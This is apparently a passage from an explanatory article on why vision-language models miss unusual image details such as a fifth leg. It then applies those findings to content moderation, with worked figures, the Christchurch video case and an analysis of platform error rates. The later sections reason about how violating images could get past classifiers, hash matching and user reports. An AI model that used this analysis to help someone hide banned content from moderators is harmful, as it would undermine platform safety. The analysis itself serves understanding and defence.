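Other evidence suggests that the models encode the information they need. Vo and colleagues studied a small version of LLaVA-OneVision, whose image encoder turns a picture into features that its language part uses. They trained a linear classifier to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones. It was right 95.3% of the time with features from the image encoder and 89.1% of the time with features from the last layer of the language part. The complete model was right on only 49.7% of the same pictures, no better than guessing, and gave the usual answer for 99.4% of the five-legged animals.

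The information about the extra leg was therefore still present just before the model answered. But the linear classifier had trained on 5,598 pictures for this one task, and the complete model had not. The classifier may also have detected traces of the editing that added the fifth leg, rather than the leg itself.

Vo and colleagues repeated the experiment with four or five plain rectangles, which have no usual number. The linear classifier was right 99.4% of the time. The complete model was right 65.5% of the time, which was better than with familiar subjects but still far below the classifier. This fits the explanation that the language part makes poor use of the image features and a strong prior makes the result worse.

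### Hiding the subject and highlighting the part

If a model gives the usual number because it recognises the subject, making the subject harder to recognise should improve accuracy. When Vo and colleagues removed or substantially changed the backgrounds of their pictures, average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.1%, and the share of answers that matched the predicted wrong answer fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. A background can therefore make a wrong number more likely, just as a pasture can for the label "cow".

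Removing the background can also make the important part easier to see, as Alam (2026) points out in *Beyond Perception Errors*. Alam instead flipped the pictures vertically, which makes them look less familiar but keeps all the details. Across 14 models and four of the VLMBias subjects, this raised accuracy only from 11.6% to 13.3%. The comparison is rough because the models and subjects differ, but the small gain suggests that part of the 21-point gain came from making the important part easier to see.

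Alam also reworded the question. Instead of asking for the legs of "this animal", it asked the models to count the visible legs and report them as "ITEMs". The new wording alone raised accuracy to 15.0%, and combining it with the flipped pictures raised it to 20.7%. The combination helped all 14 models. On animals, average accuracy rose from 3.6% to 22.2%. Alam attributes this to weakening the familiar link between the picture and the question, but the word "visible" may also have helped by making clear that the model should report what is in the picture, not what is normal for the animal.

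Alzahrani and colleagues found that replacing "parrot" with "animal" in their questions made almost no difference, so the subject's name can't be what triggers the prior. They then blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which raised accuracy by 4.3 points and reduced the share of usual answers by 4.8 points. They take this as evidence that recognising the subject causes some of the errors. However, leaving only the legs or ears sharp also shows the model where to look, which could help even if the subject were still easy to recognise.

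They also measured attention, which determines how much each part of the image contributes to the model's next calculation. The model scores each part and converts the scores into shares of attention with softmax, the same formula that classifiers use to produce probabilities. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the parts to be counted got 35% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong, and in Gemma-3-4B they got 20% more. This correlation doesn't show that more attention causes right answers, because a clearly visible extra ear could both attract more attention and be easier to count.

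To test for a causal effect, the researchers increased the attention directly. Adding $\log 3$ to a part's score triples $e^{z_j}$, so if the ears had 10% of the attention, their share would rise to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. They made such changes in a small share of each model's attention calculations, and sometimes also hid the rest of the image from those calculations. Accuracy on altered pictures rose by an average of 3.3 points in the 14 open models.

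The model received no new information about the image, so some of its errors must come from underusing what it already had. But the 3.3-point effect is small compared with the 42-point gap between normal and altered pictures, and it is optimistic because Alzahrani and colleagues tried 12 settings and reported the best one for each model. The method also requires someone to mark the important part of the picture beforehand, so it can't find an unexpected detail by itself.

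### Which details do models overlook?

Models overlook missing parts more often than added ones. In CounterCount, they gave the usual number for 64 to 67% of pictures with parts removed, such as an animal with three legs instead of four, compared with 22 to 36% of pictures with parts added, such as two extra tails. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that the models fill in the missing parts from prior knowledge.

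It is often right to assume that an unseen part is there. If an ordinary photograph shows three of a dog's legs, the fourth is probably behind one of the others, so "four" is a sensible answer to how many legs the dog has. Occlusion can't explain a fifth leg. The CounterCount pictures show the edited area clearly, and people answered questions about them correctly, but a model trained on photographs with hidden legs may treat a missing leg as hidden too.

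Accuracy also varied a lot between subjects. On altered pictures, the models averaged 20% for insects, spiders and other crawling creatures, 29% for mythical creatures, 78% for flags and food, and 82% for buildings. They gave the usual number for 73% of the crawling creatures but only 9% of the buildings. The strength of the prior may explain much of this, since nearly every spider has eight legs, while a cottage can have one chimney or three. But spiders also have more parts to count, so priors don't explain the whole difference.

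The size of the detail also seems to matter. In VLMBias, the models were right on 17.6% of the shoe logos but only 0.4% of the car logos, which take up less of the picture. Enlarging the whole image from 384 to 1,152 pixels on its longer side raised average accuracy only from 15.4% to 18.3%.

Models do much better with colour. In *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025), Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues found that models named altered colours correctly over 80% of the time. So a strong prior, such as the expectation that strawberries are red, doesn't always outweigh the image. Colour usually covers a large part of an object, and naming it doesn't require finding and tracking separate parts. This again suggests that difficulty with counting contributes to the errors on legs and stripes.

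Earlier tests with altered pictures also produced higher scores, with GPT-4o reaching 81.2% and 89.4% on two that Vo and colleagues list. These tests use yes-or-no questions that mention the odd feature, such as whether a car has square wheels. Vo and colleagues object that such wording can push a model towards its prior expectations. But it also identifies the feature to check, whereas someone looking for unusual pictures in a large collection usually doesn't know what to ask about.

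### Warnings, reasoning and tools

Warnings and similar prompts help a little. When Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some images were altered and told them to count only what they saw, accuracy on altered pictures rose from 49.5% to 53.8%. People scored about 98% with or without the warning. In VLMBias, telling the models not to rely on prior knowledge raised accuracy by 1.9 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.7. Asking them to locate each leg before counting raised accuracy on the animals by only 0.7 points.

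Reasoning brought similarly small gains in CounterCount. Alzahrani and colleagues switched it on for two Qwen3.5 and two Gemma 4 models, with up to 16,384 tokens (pieces of text) per answer. Accuracy on altered pictures rose by 3.8 points when the models chose from four options and by 4.6 points when they completed a sentence. These figures come from one run of each model, and answers can vary between runs. Reasoning in text can't help much if the model starts by misreading the picture.

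In VLMBias, accuracy rose to about 40% as reasoning got longer, then fell. Vo and colleagues conclude that too much reasoning lowers accuracy. But the models set their own reasoning length, and harder pictures may have led to longer reasoning. To show that long reasoning causes errors, researchers would have to vary its length on the same pictures.

Vo and colleagues found that o4-mini was only slightly more accurate when it had image tools, which a model can use to crop and enlarge the relevant part of an image. Its average accuracy was 23.2% without tools and 25.1% in ChatGPT, where it could run programs to edit the image. It used the tools on only about 30% of the questions, and its accuracy on those averaged 51.6%.

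o4-mini chose when to use the tools and may have chosen easier questions, so these results don't show that using them every time would double the score. The effect also depended on the subject. When o4-mini used tools, it answered 75% of the chess questions correctly, but only 8.3% of the animal questions. Enlarging the picture of a five-legged animal evidently wasn't enough to make it count the legs correctly.

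Models that mark each object before giving a total were far more accurate at counting legs. Moondream-2B, a very small model that outputs a position for each item it counts, scored 74.4% on the altered animals, compared with 2.1% for the five large models. Molmo-72B, which does not always mark positions, scored 90.1% on the animals when it did. The total follows from the marked positions, so a remembered number is less likely to replace the count.

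But marking positions is not a general solution. On the patterned grids, Moondream-2B answered none correctly and Molmo-72B scored 14.0%, both below the 22.4% average of the large models. The wording of the question also affected whether the Molmo models marked positions. They did so 63% of the time when told to count but only 39% of the time when asked how many there were, although the answer is the same.

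Alam tried to fix this by training two small Qwen models on computer-drawn birds and normally four-legged animals with varying numbers of legs. Before training, neither model got any of the altered animals in VLMBias right. Training on correct answers raised their accuracy on these animals to 34.6% and 21.8%. Gains on the other subjects, such as shoes with an extra stripe, were small and inconsistent.

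### Have newer models improved?

Newer models have improved unevenly. Vo and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5, which averaged 30.7% on VLMBias, compared with 20.3% for o4-mini, the best of the original five models. Most of the gain came from chess pieces, where GPT-5 scored 84.7%, while it scored only 4.8% on animal legs. xAI's Grok 4 averaged 17.7%.

Alam tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and open models with as few as three billion parameters. Because the average of 11.6% on four VLMBias subjects includes these small models, it is weak evidence about the best models of the time.

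Making models larger has had mixed effects. In VLMBias, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL gave the predicted wrong answer more often than the 7-billion-parameter version (67.9% against 52.6%). Vo and colleagues suggest that larger models have stronger priors because they contain more knowledge. In CounterCount, however, larger models generally did better on altered pictures than smaller ones in the same family, with Gemma 3 as the exception. A larger model may have a stronger prior about how many legs a dog has and also count legs more accurately, so the result could depend on which effect grows faster with size.

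Another of Alam's tests shows that reasoning can sometimes completely overcome a familiar expectation. He gave models finished boards from four games, such as noughts and crosses, and asked who had won or lost. The question stated either the normal rule or a reversed one, such as three in a row losing. The boards were the same in both cases, and guessing would give 50%. The 14 models averaged 67.1% with the normal rules and 52.5% with the reversed ones. When Alam replaced "winner" and "loser" with made-up words, the gap shrank from 14.6 points to 2.3.

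When instructed to reason step by step, GPT-5.2 scored at least 99% in all four games under both sets of rules, so a strong model can put aside a familiar rule when given a different one in the question. Noticing a fifth leg is a different problem because the model has to recognize from the picture alone that the animal is unusual.

The CounterCount results for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna don't settle how well 2026 models can notice a detail that breaks a pattern, because both answered with reasoning switched off. Reasoning helped four open models only slightly, but it may help larger closed models more, especially if they can also enlarge parts of the image.

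## Can such failures hide content from automated search and review?

Mistaking a swimming alligator for a cliff does little harm in someone's photo album, but such errors matter more in content moderation, where software and people check uploads against a platform's rules, if software selects which uploads people will see. Janelle Shane half-jokingly suggested on her blog, AI Weirdness, that surrealism might get something past a neural network. On a large platform, though, a picture also has to get past lists of known pictures, other users and human reviewers.

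### An alligator for sale

Suppose an online marketplace bans the sale of live alligators, and a seller uploads a new photo of one swimming. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) describes the main ways a large platform could catch the photo.

Matching software compares each upload with material the platform has already found to break its rules. It typically reduces a picture to a short digital fingerprint and looks for identical or nearly identical stored fingerprints. Meta usually removes whatever matches. The seller's photograph is new, so matching misses it. Matching would also miss a new photograph of an alligator on a riverbank, so the picture's unusualness is not the cause.

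Classifiers can catch new violations. Depending on the result, Meta's AI removes an item, shows it to fewer people, sends it to a human reviewer or does nothing. If the classifier labels the photograph of the alligator "cliff", the photograph's score for banned animals is probably close to zero, so the system leaves it up without sending it to a reviewer. Nobody notices the mistake, because the system treats harmless pictures of cliffs the same way.

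A vision-language model may do better, because models that learn from captions classify the unusual photographs in ImageNet-A far more accurately than older classifiers did, and some can also take the advertisement's text as input. But such a model can still miss a violation that consists of one odd detail. The models Vo and colleagues tested usually missed an altered shoe logo, which would be a serious weakness in a search for counterfeit shoes.

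Vision-language models usually need much more computation than a simple classifier, so a platform might use one only on images that a classifier has already flagged. The model would then never see the violations that the classifier misses. If the classifier flags 20% of unusual violations and the model recognises 90% of those, together they catch 18%. If the model checked every upload, and its mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, together they would catch 92%.

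User reports can bring the photograph back into the review queue. They don't depend on software recognising an alligator, but someone has to see the advertisement, object to it and report it. In the first half of 2025, Instagram received about 415,000 notices of allegedly illegal content under the EU's rules, and Meta removed or restricted something in only about 21% of cases.

Human reviewers get both user reports and items that software selected. Meta's software orders this queue by how severe an item is, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. If that likelihood comes from the classifier that mislabeled an alligator as a cliff, a user's report of the alligator picture could wait a long time. Formal notices of illegal content always go to a person, and Meta's median time to act on them was 29 hours. Reviewers also make mistakes, and because Meta applies the original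 decision to duplicate notices, one mistake can decide later complaints about the same picture.

Meta removed 14.3 million items from Instagram in the EU in that half-year, 86% of them automatically. Nearly half of the total was spam, and without it the automated share falls to 74%. Automation accounted for 92% of removals for adult nudity and sexual activity, but only 35% for restricted goods such as drugs and firearms. These percentages cover only what Meta found, so they don't show how much it missed.

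### How 5% of violations become 46% of misses

Suppose a platform receives 10 million uploads, of which 1,000 break the rules. Of these 1,000, 50 are unusual in some way that confuses the software. It catches 95% of the usual violations and 20% of the unusual ones. On average, that gives:

| | Violations | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 950 | 902.5 | 47.5 |
| Unusual | 50 | 10 | 40 |
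| Total | 1,000 | 912.5 | 87.5 |

With these invented numbers, the software catches 91% of all violations, but the unusual images, only 5% of the violations, make up about 46% of the misses (40 of 87.5). The result depends on the numbers chosen. If only 10 of the 1,000 violations were unusual, they would make up about 14% of the misses.

The platform could lower the score at which the software flags an image. If this flagged another 1% of the 9,999,000 harmless uploads, it would add about 100,000 false alarms. Even if the lower threshold caught all 87.5 missed violations, reviewers would have to check more than 1,100 harmless images for each additional violation found. At 30 seconds per image, the false alarms would take about 830 hours to check.

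Lowering the threshold for flagging images might not catch the unusual ones. It helps with violations that scored just below the old threshold, such as a blurred picture of something familiar, but an alligator that the classifier confidently labels "cliff" may score lower than thousands of harmless pictures of crocodile-skin handbags. A detector of unfamiliar images could flag some of these cases, but it would add false alarms.

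### When a search ranks a picture too low

Image search doesn't remove a picture that the software misreads, but it may rank it so low that nobody finds it. Many search systems rely on the lists of numbers, or embeddings, that a model like CLIP produces for pictures and texts. With each embedding scaled so that its length as a vector is one, the system ranks each picture $v$ for a query $q$ by

$$\text{similarity} = q \cdot v = \sum_i q_i v_i$$

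Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for "sofa" and one for "leopard". An ordinary sofa is (0.96, 0.28) and a sofa with a leopard-print cover is (0.6, 0.8). The query "sofa" is (1, 0), so the ordinary sofa scores 0.96 and the leopard-print one 0.6. In a collection with 5,000 ordinary sofas, the leopard-print sofa would rank below all of them. The query "leopard-print sofa" is about (0.71, 0.71), so the leopard-print sofa would rank first, with a score of 0.99 compared with 0.88 for an ordinary sofa.

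Someone who knows what is odd about a picture may therefore find it easily by searching for that detail, even when a search for the general category misses it. A precise query will not always work as well as it does here, because real embeddings have hundreds of numbers that rarely stand for one thing each, and Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP only partly combines features by simple addition.

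Moderators can also start from a known picture and search for similar ones. This works less well when the copies have changed. Liu and colleagues, who measured how common edits move the embeddings of CLIP and DINOv2, use this score as one of their measures:

$$R = \frac{1 - \text{lowest similarity between any two versions}}{2}$$

If every edited version has the same embedding, $R$ is 0. If the two least similar versions have a similarity of 0.8, $R$ is 0.1, and a search that uses one of them to find pictures with a similarity above 0.9 would miss the other. Vision transformers were more stable than convolutional networks of similar size under every type of edit in the study. Liu and colleagues didn't test a search engine, so their results don't show how many copies a real search would miss.

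### The Christchurch video

In March 2019 a gunman killed dozens of people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. Facebook's AI did not detect the video, although, as Fortune (2019) reports, executives from Facebook and YouTube had told US congressional hearings over the previous two years that they were investing heavily in AI to block violent videos before anyone saw them.

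Guy Rosen, then a vice president at Facebook, explained why in the company blog post *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019). He wrote that a system needs many thousands of examples to learn a type of content. Facebook had enough examples of nudity, terrorist propaganda and graphic violence in general, but not of this particular kind of video, because such events are rare. Rosen added that if the software flagged thousands of harmless but similar-looking video game streams, reviewers could miss the real attack among them.

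His two reasons match the worked example, where rare violations are hard to detect and a looser threshold buries them in false alarms. But this is a company's account of its own failure, and it includes no scores. The video may have fallen just short of the threshold, or the software may have found nothing suspicious in it. A slightly looser threshold would have helped only if the video had fallen just short.

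User reports failed as well. The live broadcast had fewer than 200 views, and no viewer reported it while it was live. The first report arrived 29 minutes after the broadcast started and 12 minutes after it ended. At the time, Facebook sped up review of recently live videos only if the report was about suicide. This report gave another reason, so it went through a different procedure. That delay was unrelated to image recognition. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police, by which time it had about 4,000 views.

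A Facebook spokesperson told Wired, in an article reproduced on Stanford Law School's page *Why The New Zealand Shooting Video Keeps Circulating*, that the company added each version of the video it found to a database so that software could remove it if someone uploaded it again. Rosen reports that in the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked over 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 more after people had posted them. Matching therefore stopped about 80% of the copies Facebook found at upload, and the true share was lower if other copies went unnoticed.

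Facebook eventually found more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video. Some people had edited it to avoid detection, while others had unintentionally made it harder to match by filming a screen or cutting the video for a news report. Facebook also began comparing soundtracks, which can reveal a copy even when the picture has changed too much to match.

### Deserts mistaken for nudity

Software also flags harmless images that share a visual feature with forbidden ones. Gizmodo reports that in 2017 London's Metropolitan Police was already using image recognition to search seized devices for pictures of drugs, guns and money. The software was much less reliable at detecting nudity. Mark Stokes, the force's head of digital forensics, told The Telegraph that it sometimes mistook a picture of a desert for an indecent image. PetaPixel's *UK Police Have a Porn-Spotting AI That Gets Confused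 by Desert Photos* (2017) quotes him explaining that many people have desert screensavers and that the software mistakes the sand for skin colour.

If Stokes is right, skin colour was a shortcut, like the spots on the sofa. He gave no error rate and described no test of the explanation, such as changing the colour of the sand. But the case shows that even a very common type of picture can cause false alarms if it was rare among the harmless training examples. One popular screensaver could then cause the same false alarm on many devices.

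The force had searched 53,000 devices in the previous year and hoped to have a system that could do the work within two or three years, partly to spare officers the psychological harm of viewing the material. In April 2026, according to the OECD's *Metropolitan Police Trials AI to Identify Child Abuse Victims Faster* (2026), it was trialling AI that grades such images under human oversight. Unlike platforms, officers are searching a suspect's device, where violations may be far more common than one in 10,000, so a false alarm rate that would overwhelm a platform might be acceptable.

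### What published error rates measure

Platforms now publish some error rates, but mostly for wrongful removals. In moderation, precision is the share of removals that were correct, and recall is the share of violations that the platform removed.

Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company checks samples of content it has removed. If the software mistakes a violating image for something harmless, the image isn't removed and can't appear in these samples. Meta's precision could therefore be perfect even if it missed every unusual violation.

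In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta reported precision of over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. By the end of June 2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta also says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in the third quarter of 2025, but people posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

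TikTok's figures look better. Its *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, when it removed about 27.8 million items in the EU. But Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* says that TikTok removed about 175 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million, or 4.8%. These figures cover different regions and periods and use different definitions, so they don't contradict each other, but they show how much an error rate depends on what is counted.

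TikTok also gives a "proactive removal rate" of 99.1% for that quarter, the share of removed videos that it took down before anyone reported them. This rate leaves out every violation that nobody found, so it doesn't measure recall. In the worked example, the software catches 912.5 of the 1,000 violations. If users report only nine of the rest, the proactive rate is 912.5/921.5, or 99%, even though the software missed 80% of the unusual images. If users reported more of the missed images, the platform would remove more violations, but its proactive rate would fall.

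The systems look much less accurate when judged by appeals. The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users appealed internally. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears disputes with platforms, overturned more than half of the decisions on adult nudity and sexual activity that it could review, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025). Across all subjects, it disagreed with platforms in 59% of reviewable cases between April 2025 and March 2026.

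A platform can have high precision and still see many of its appealed removals reversed, because people appeal mainly when they think a decision was wrong. Suppose a platform makes 10,000 removals with a precision of 91%. If half of the 900 people with a wrongful removal appeal, and 3% of the other 9,100 do, there are 723 appeals, and 62% of them should succeed.

Meta's prevalence figures are its closest measure to a miss rate because they estimate how common violating content is among what people can still see. On Facebook, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits its use of large language models to close gaps in enforcement. But an earlier change in how reviewers labelled the samples raised Instagram's figure from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, a shift at least as large as the improvement on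 Facebook.

Meta has also begun to use AI to help measure prevalence. If similar models remove content and measure what is left, an image they all misclassify could be missing from both the removal count and the prevalence estimate. To find such images, people would have to label a random sample without the models' help.

Maynard's public dashboard of the EU reports for the second half of 2025 lists accuracy, precision and recall by service and language. A breakdown by language can't show whether recall is lower for unusual pictures, and an average can hide a large difference, as the 91% in the worked example does.

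### What better detection costs

In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested six moderation classifiers and nine vision-language models on pictures with a second, hidden layer of hateful content, and also tried some defences. Detection was low, though several services also missed much of the same material when it was in plain view.

One defence is to check several versions of each image, such as a smaller copy, a blurred copy and enlarged sections. Different versions make different features easier to detect, just as enlarging small objects helped with ImageNet-A. When Qu and colleagues blurred their pictures and then increased the contrast, GPT-4o's detection rate rose from 3% to 70%. But every picture in that test contained hateful content, so the test didn't measure how many harmless pictures this procedure would flag.

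Checking more versions of each image takes more computation and can cause more false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless images, and its errors on four versions are unrelated, it will flag almost 0.4% of harmless images at least once. For 10 million harmless uploads, that means about 40,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. The real increase would probably be smaller, because classifiers tend to make the same errors on different versions of an image.

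Retraining a classifier on missed images can work very well for other images of the same kind. The best classifier that Qu and colleagues trained caught 94.7% of the hateful pictures in its test, with a precision of 93.1%. Half of the test pictures were harmless, so these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would raise about 700,000 false alarms on 10 million ordinary uploads. But the harmless test pictures also had hidden layers, and ordinary photographs might be much easier to tell apart from hateful ones.

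The main difficulty with retraining is getting examples. A platform first has to find the material its classifier missed, and then someone has to look at it and label it. For events as rare as the Christchurch attack, there may never be thousands of examples. Training on one unusual image may also do little to help a classifier recognize the next, as Hendrycks and colleagues found with ImageNet-A.

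A similar approach can make search and matching less sensitive to common edits. Liu and colleagues trained their models further to keep the embeddings of edited copies close together while keeping them useful for other tasks. They report that the embeddings became more stable and remained as useful as before. This should help the system find altered copies of a known picture, but not a new picture with unusual content.

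Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose two detectors each miss 80% of unusual violations. Together they miss 64% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 80% if they make all the same mistakes. Two networks with similar training are closer to the second case, as the shared failures on ImageNet-A showed. A soundtrack, the text of a post or the behaviour of an account provides evidence that doesn't depend on recognising the picture.

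A platform that combines detectors also has to decide what to do when they disagree. If it flags an image when either detector does, it catches more violations but gets the false alarms of both. If it requires both to flag the image, it gets fewer false alarms but misses any violation that either detector misses. It could remove images automatically when both detectors flag them and send images to a person when only one does, but this takes reviewers' time.

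People are good at noticing a strange detail if they have a couple of seconds, as the experiments with five-legged animals showed. But human review is slow and expensive, can harm reviewers, and can't cover everything. In the worked example, the software misses 40 unusual violations among 10 million uploads, so reviewers who check random uploads would find one in every 250,000. Sampling posts that are spreading quickly would prevent more views for the same expense, but would miss pictures with a small audience.

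Platforms are relying less on human reviewers. TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today (2026). Its EU moderation staff fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738. Drecksler (2026) reports that Meta cut its EU moderators from about 7,700 to 5,900 in 2026, while user reports of terrorist content on Instagram rose by almost 38% from the previous half-year. The rise could mean that more of this content got past the software, that more of it was posted, or that more users reported it. On Facebook, user reports fell by at least 10% in every major category.

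Replacing reviewers with software doesn't necessarily increase the number of missed violations. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that in early tests, new systems found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. These are the company's own tests, and much of this content may be typical of its kind. Out of 1,000 violations, the software could beat people on the 950 usual ones and still do worse on the 50 unusual ones. People also help correct the software, because someone has to recognise its mistakes before it can be retrained.

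### One missed image or lasting concealment?

A single unusual image can get past automated review if it matches no known image and the classifier gives it a low enough score. Someone could also deliberately choose images that the classifier misclassifies, but testing many images is harder when a platform limits how quickly an account can post, as Meta does to counter bots.

Staying hidden is much harder, because every viewer is another chance of discovery. If each viewer reports an image with probability $r$, independently of the others, the chance that nobody has reported it after $n$ views is

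$$(1 - r)^n$$

Suppose one viewer in 1,000 reports an image that the classifier missed. After 200 views, roughly the audience of the Christchurch broadcast while it was live, there is an 82% chance that nobody has reported it. After 4,000 views, that chance falls to about 2%. An image can therefore do harm before anyone reports it, but it is unlikely to reach a large general audience unreported.

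If a reviewer makes the right decision about a reported image, software can then find copies by comparing them with the original, without having to recognize what the image shows. Matching therefore works as well for a swimming alligator as for one on a riverbank. Altered copies can still get through, as they did after the Christchurch attack, but the platform can add each new version to its database.

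Someone who uploads a new unusual picture each time can avoid matching, but every picture still has to pass the classifier. If the classifier catches 20% of such pictures and the results are independent, the chance that ten in a row get through is about 11%. If all ten exploit the same weakness, the chance could be much higher, at least until the platform discovers the weakness and retrains the classifier.

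A classifier's mistake on an unusual image could most plausibly keep it hidden for long when few people see the image, or when everyone who sees it wants it to stay, because nobody is likely to correct the mistake. In a closed group of 50 people who share forbidden material, the chance $r$ that a viewer reports an image may be close to zero, so even many views may not lead to a report. A picture on a seized device can also stay hidden if the police software ranks it as harmless, because nobody else is looking at it.
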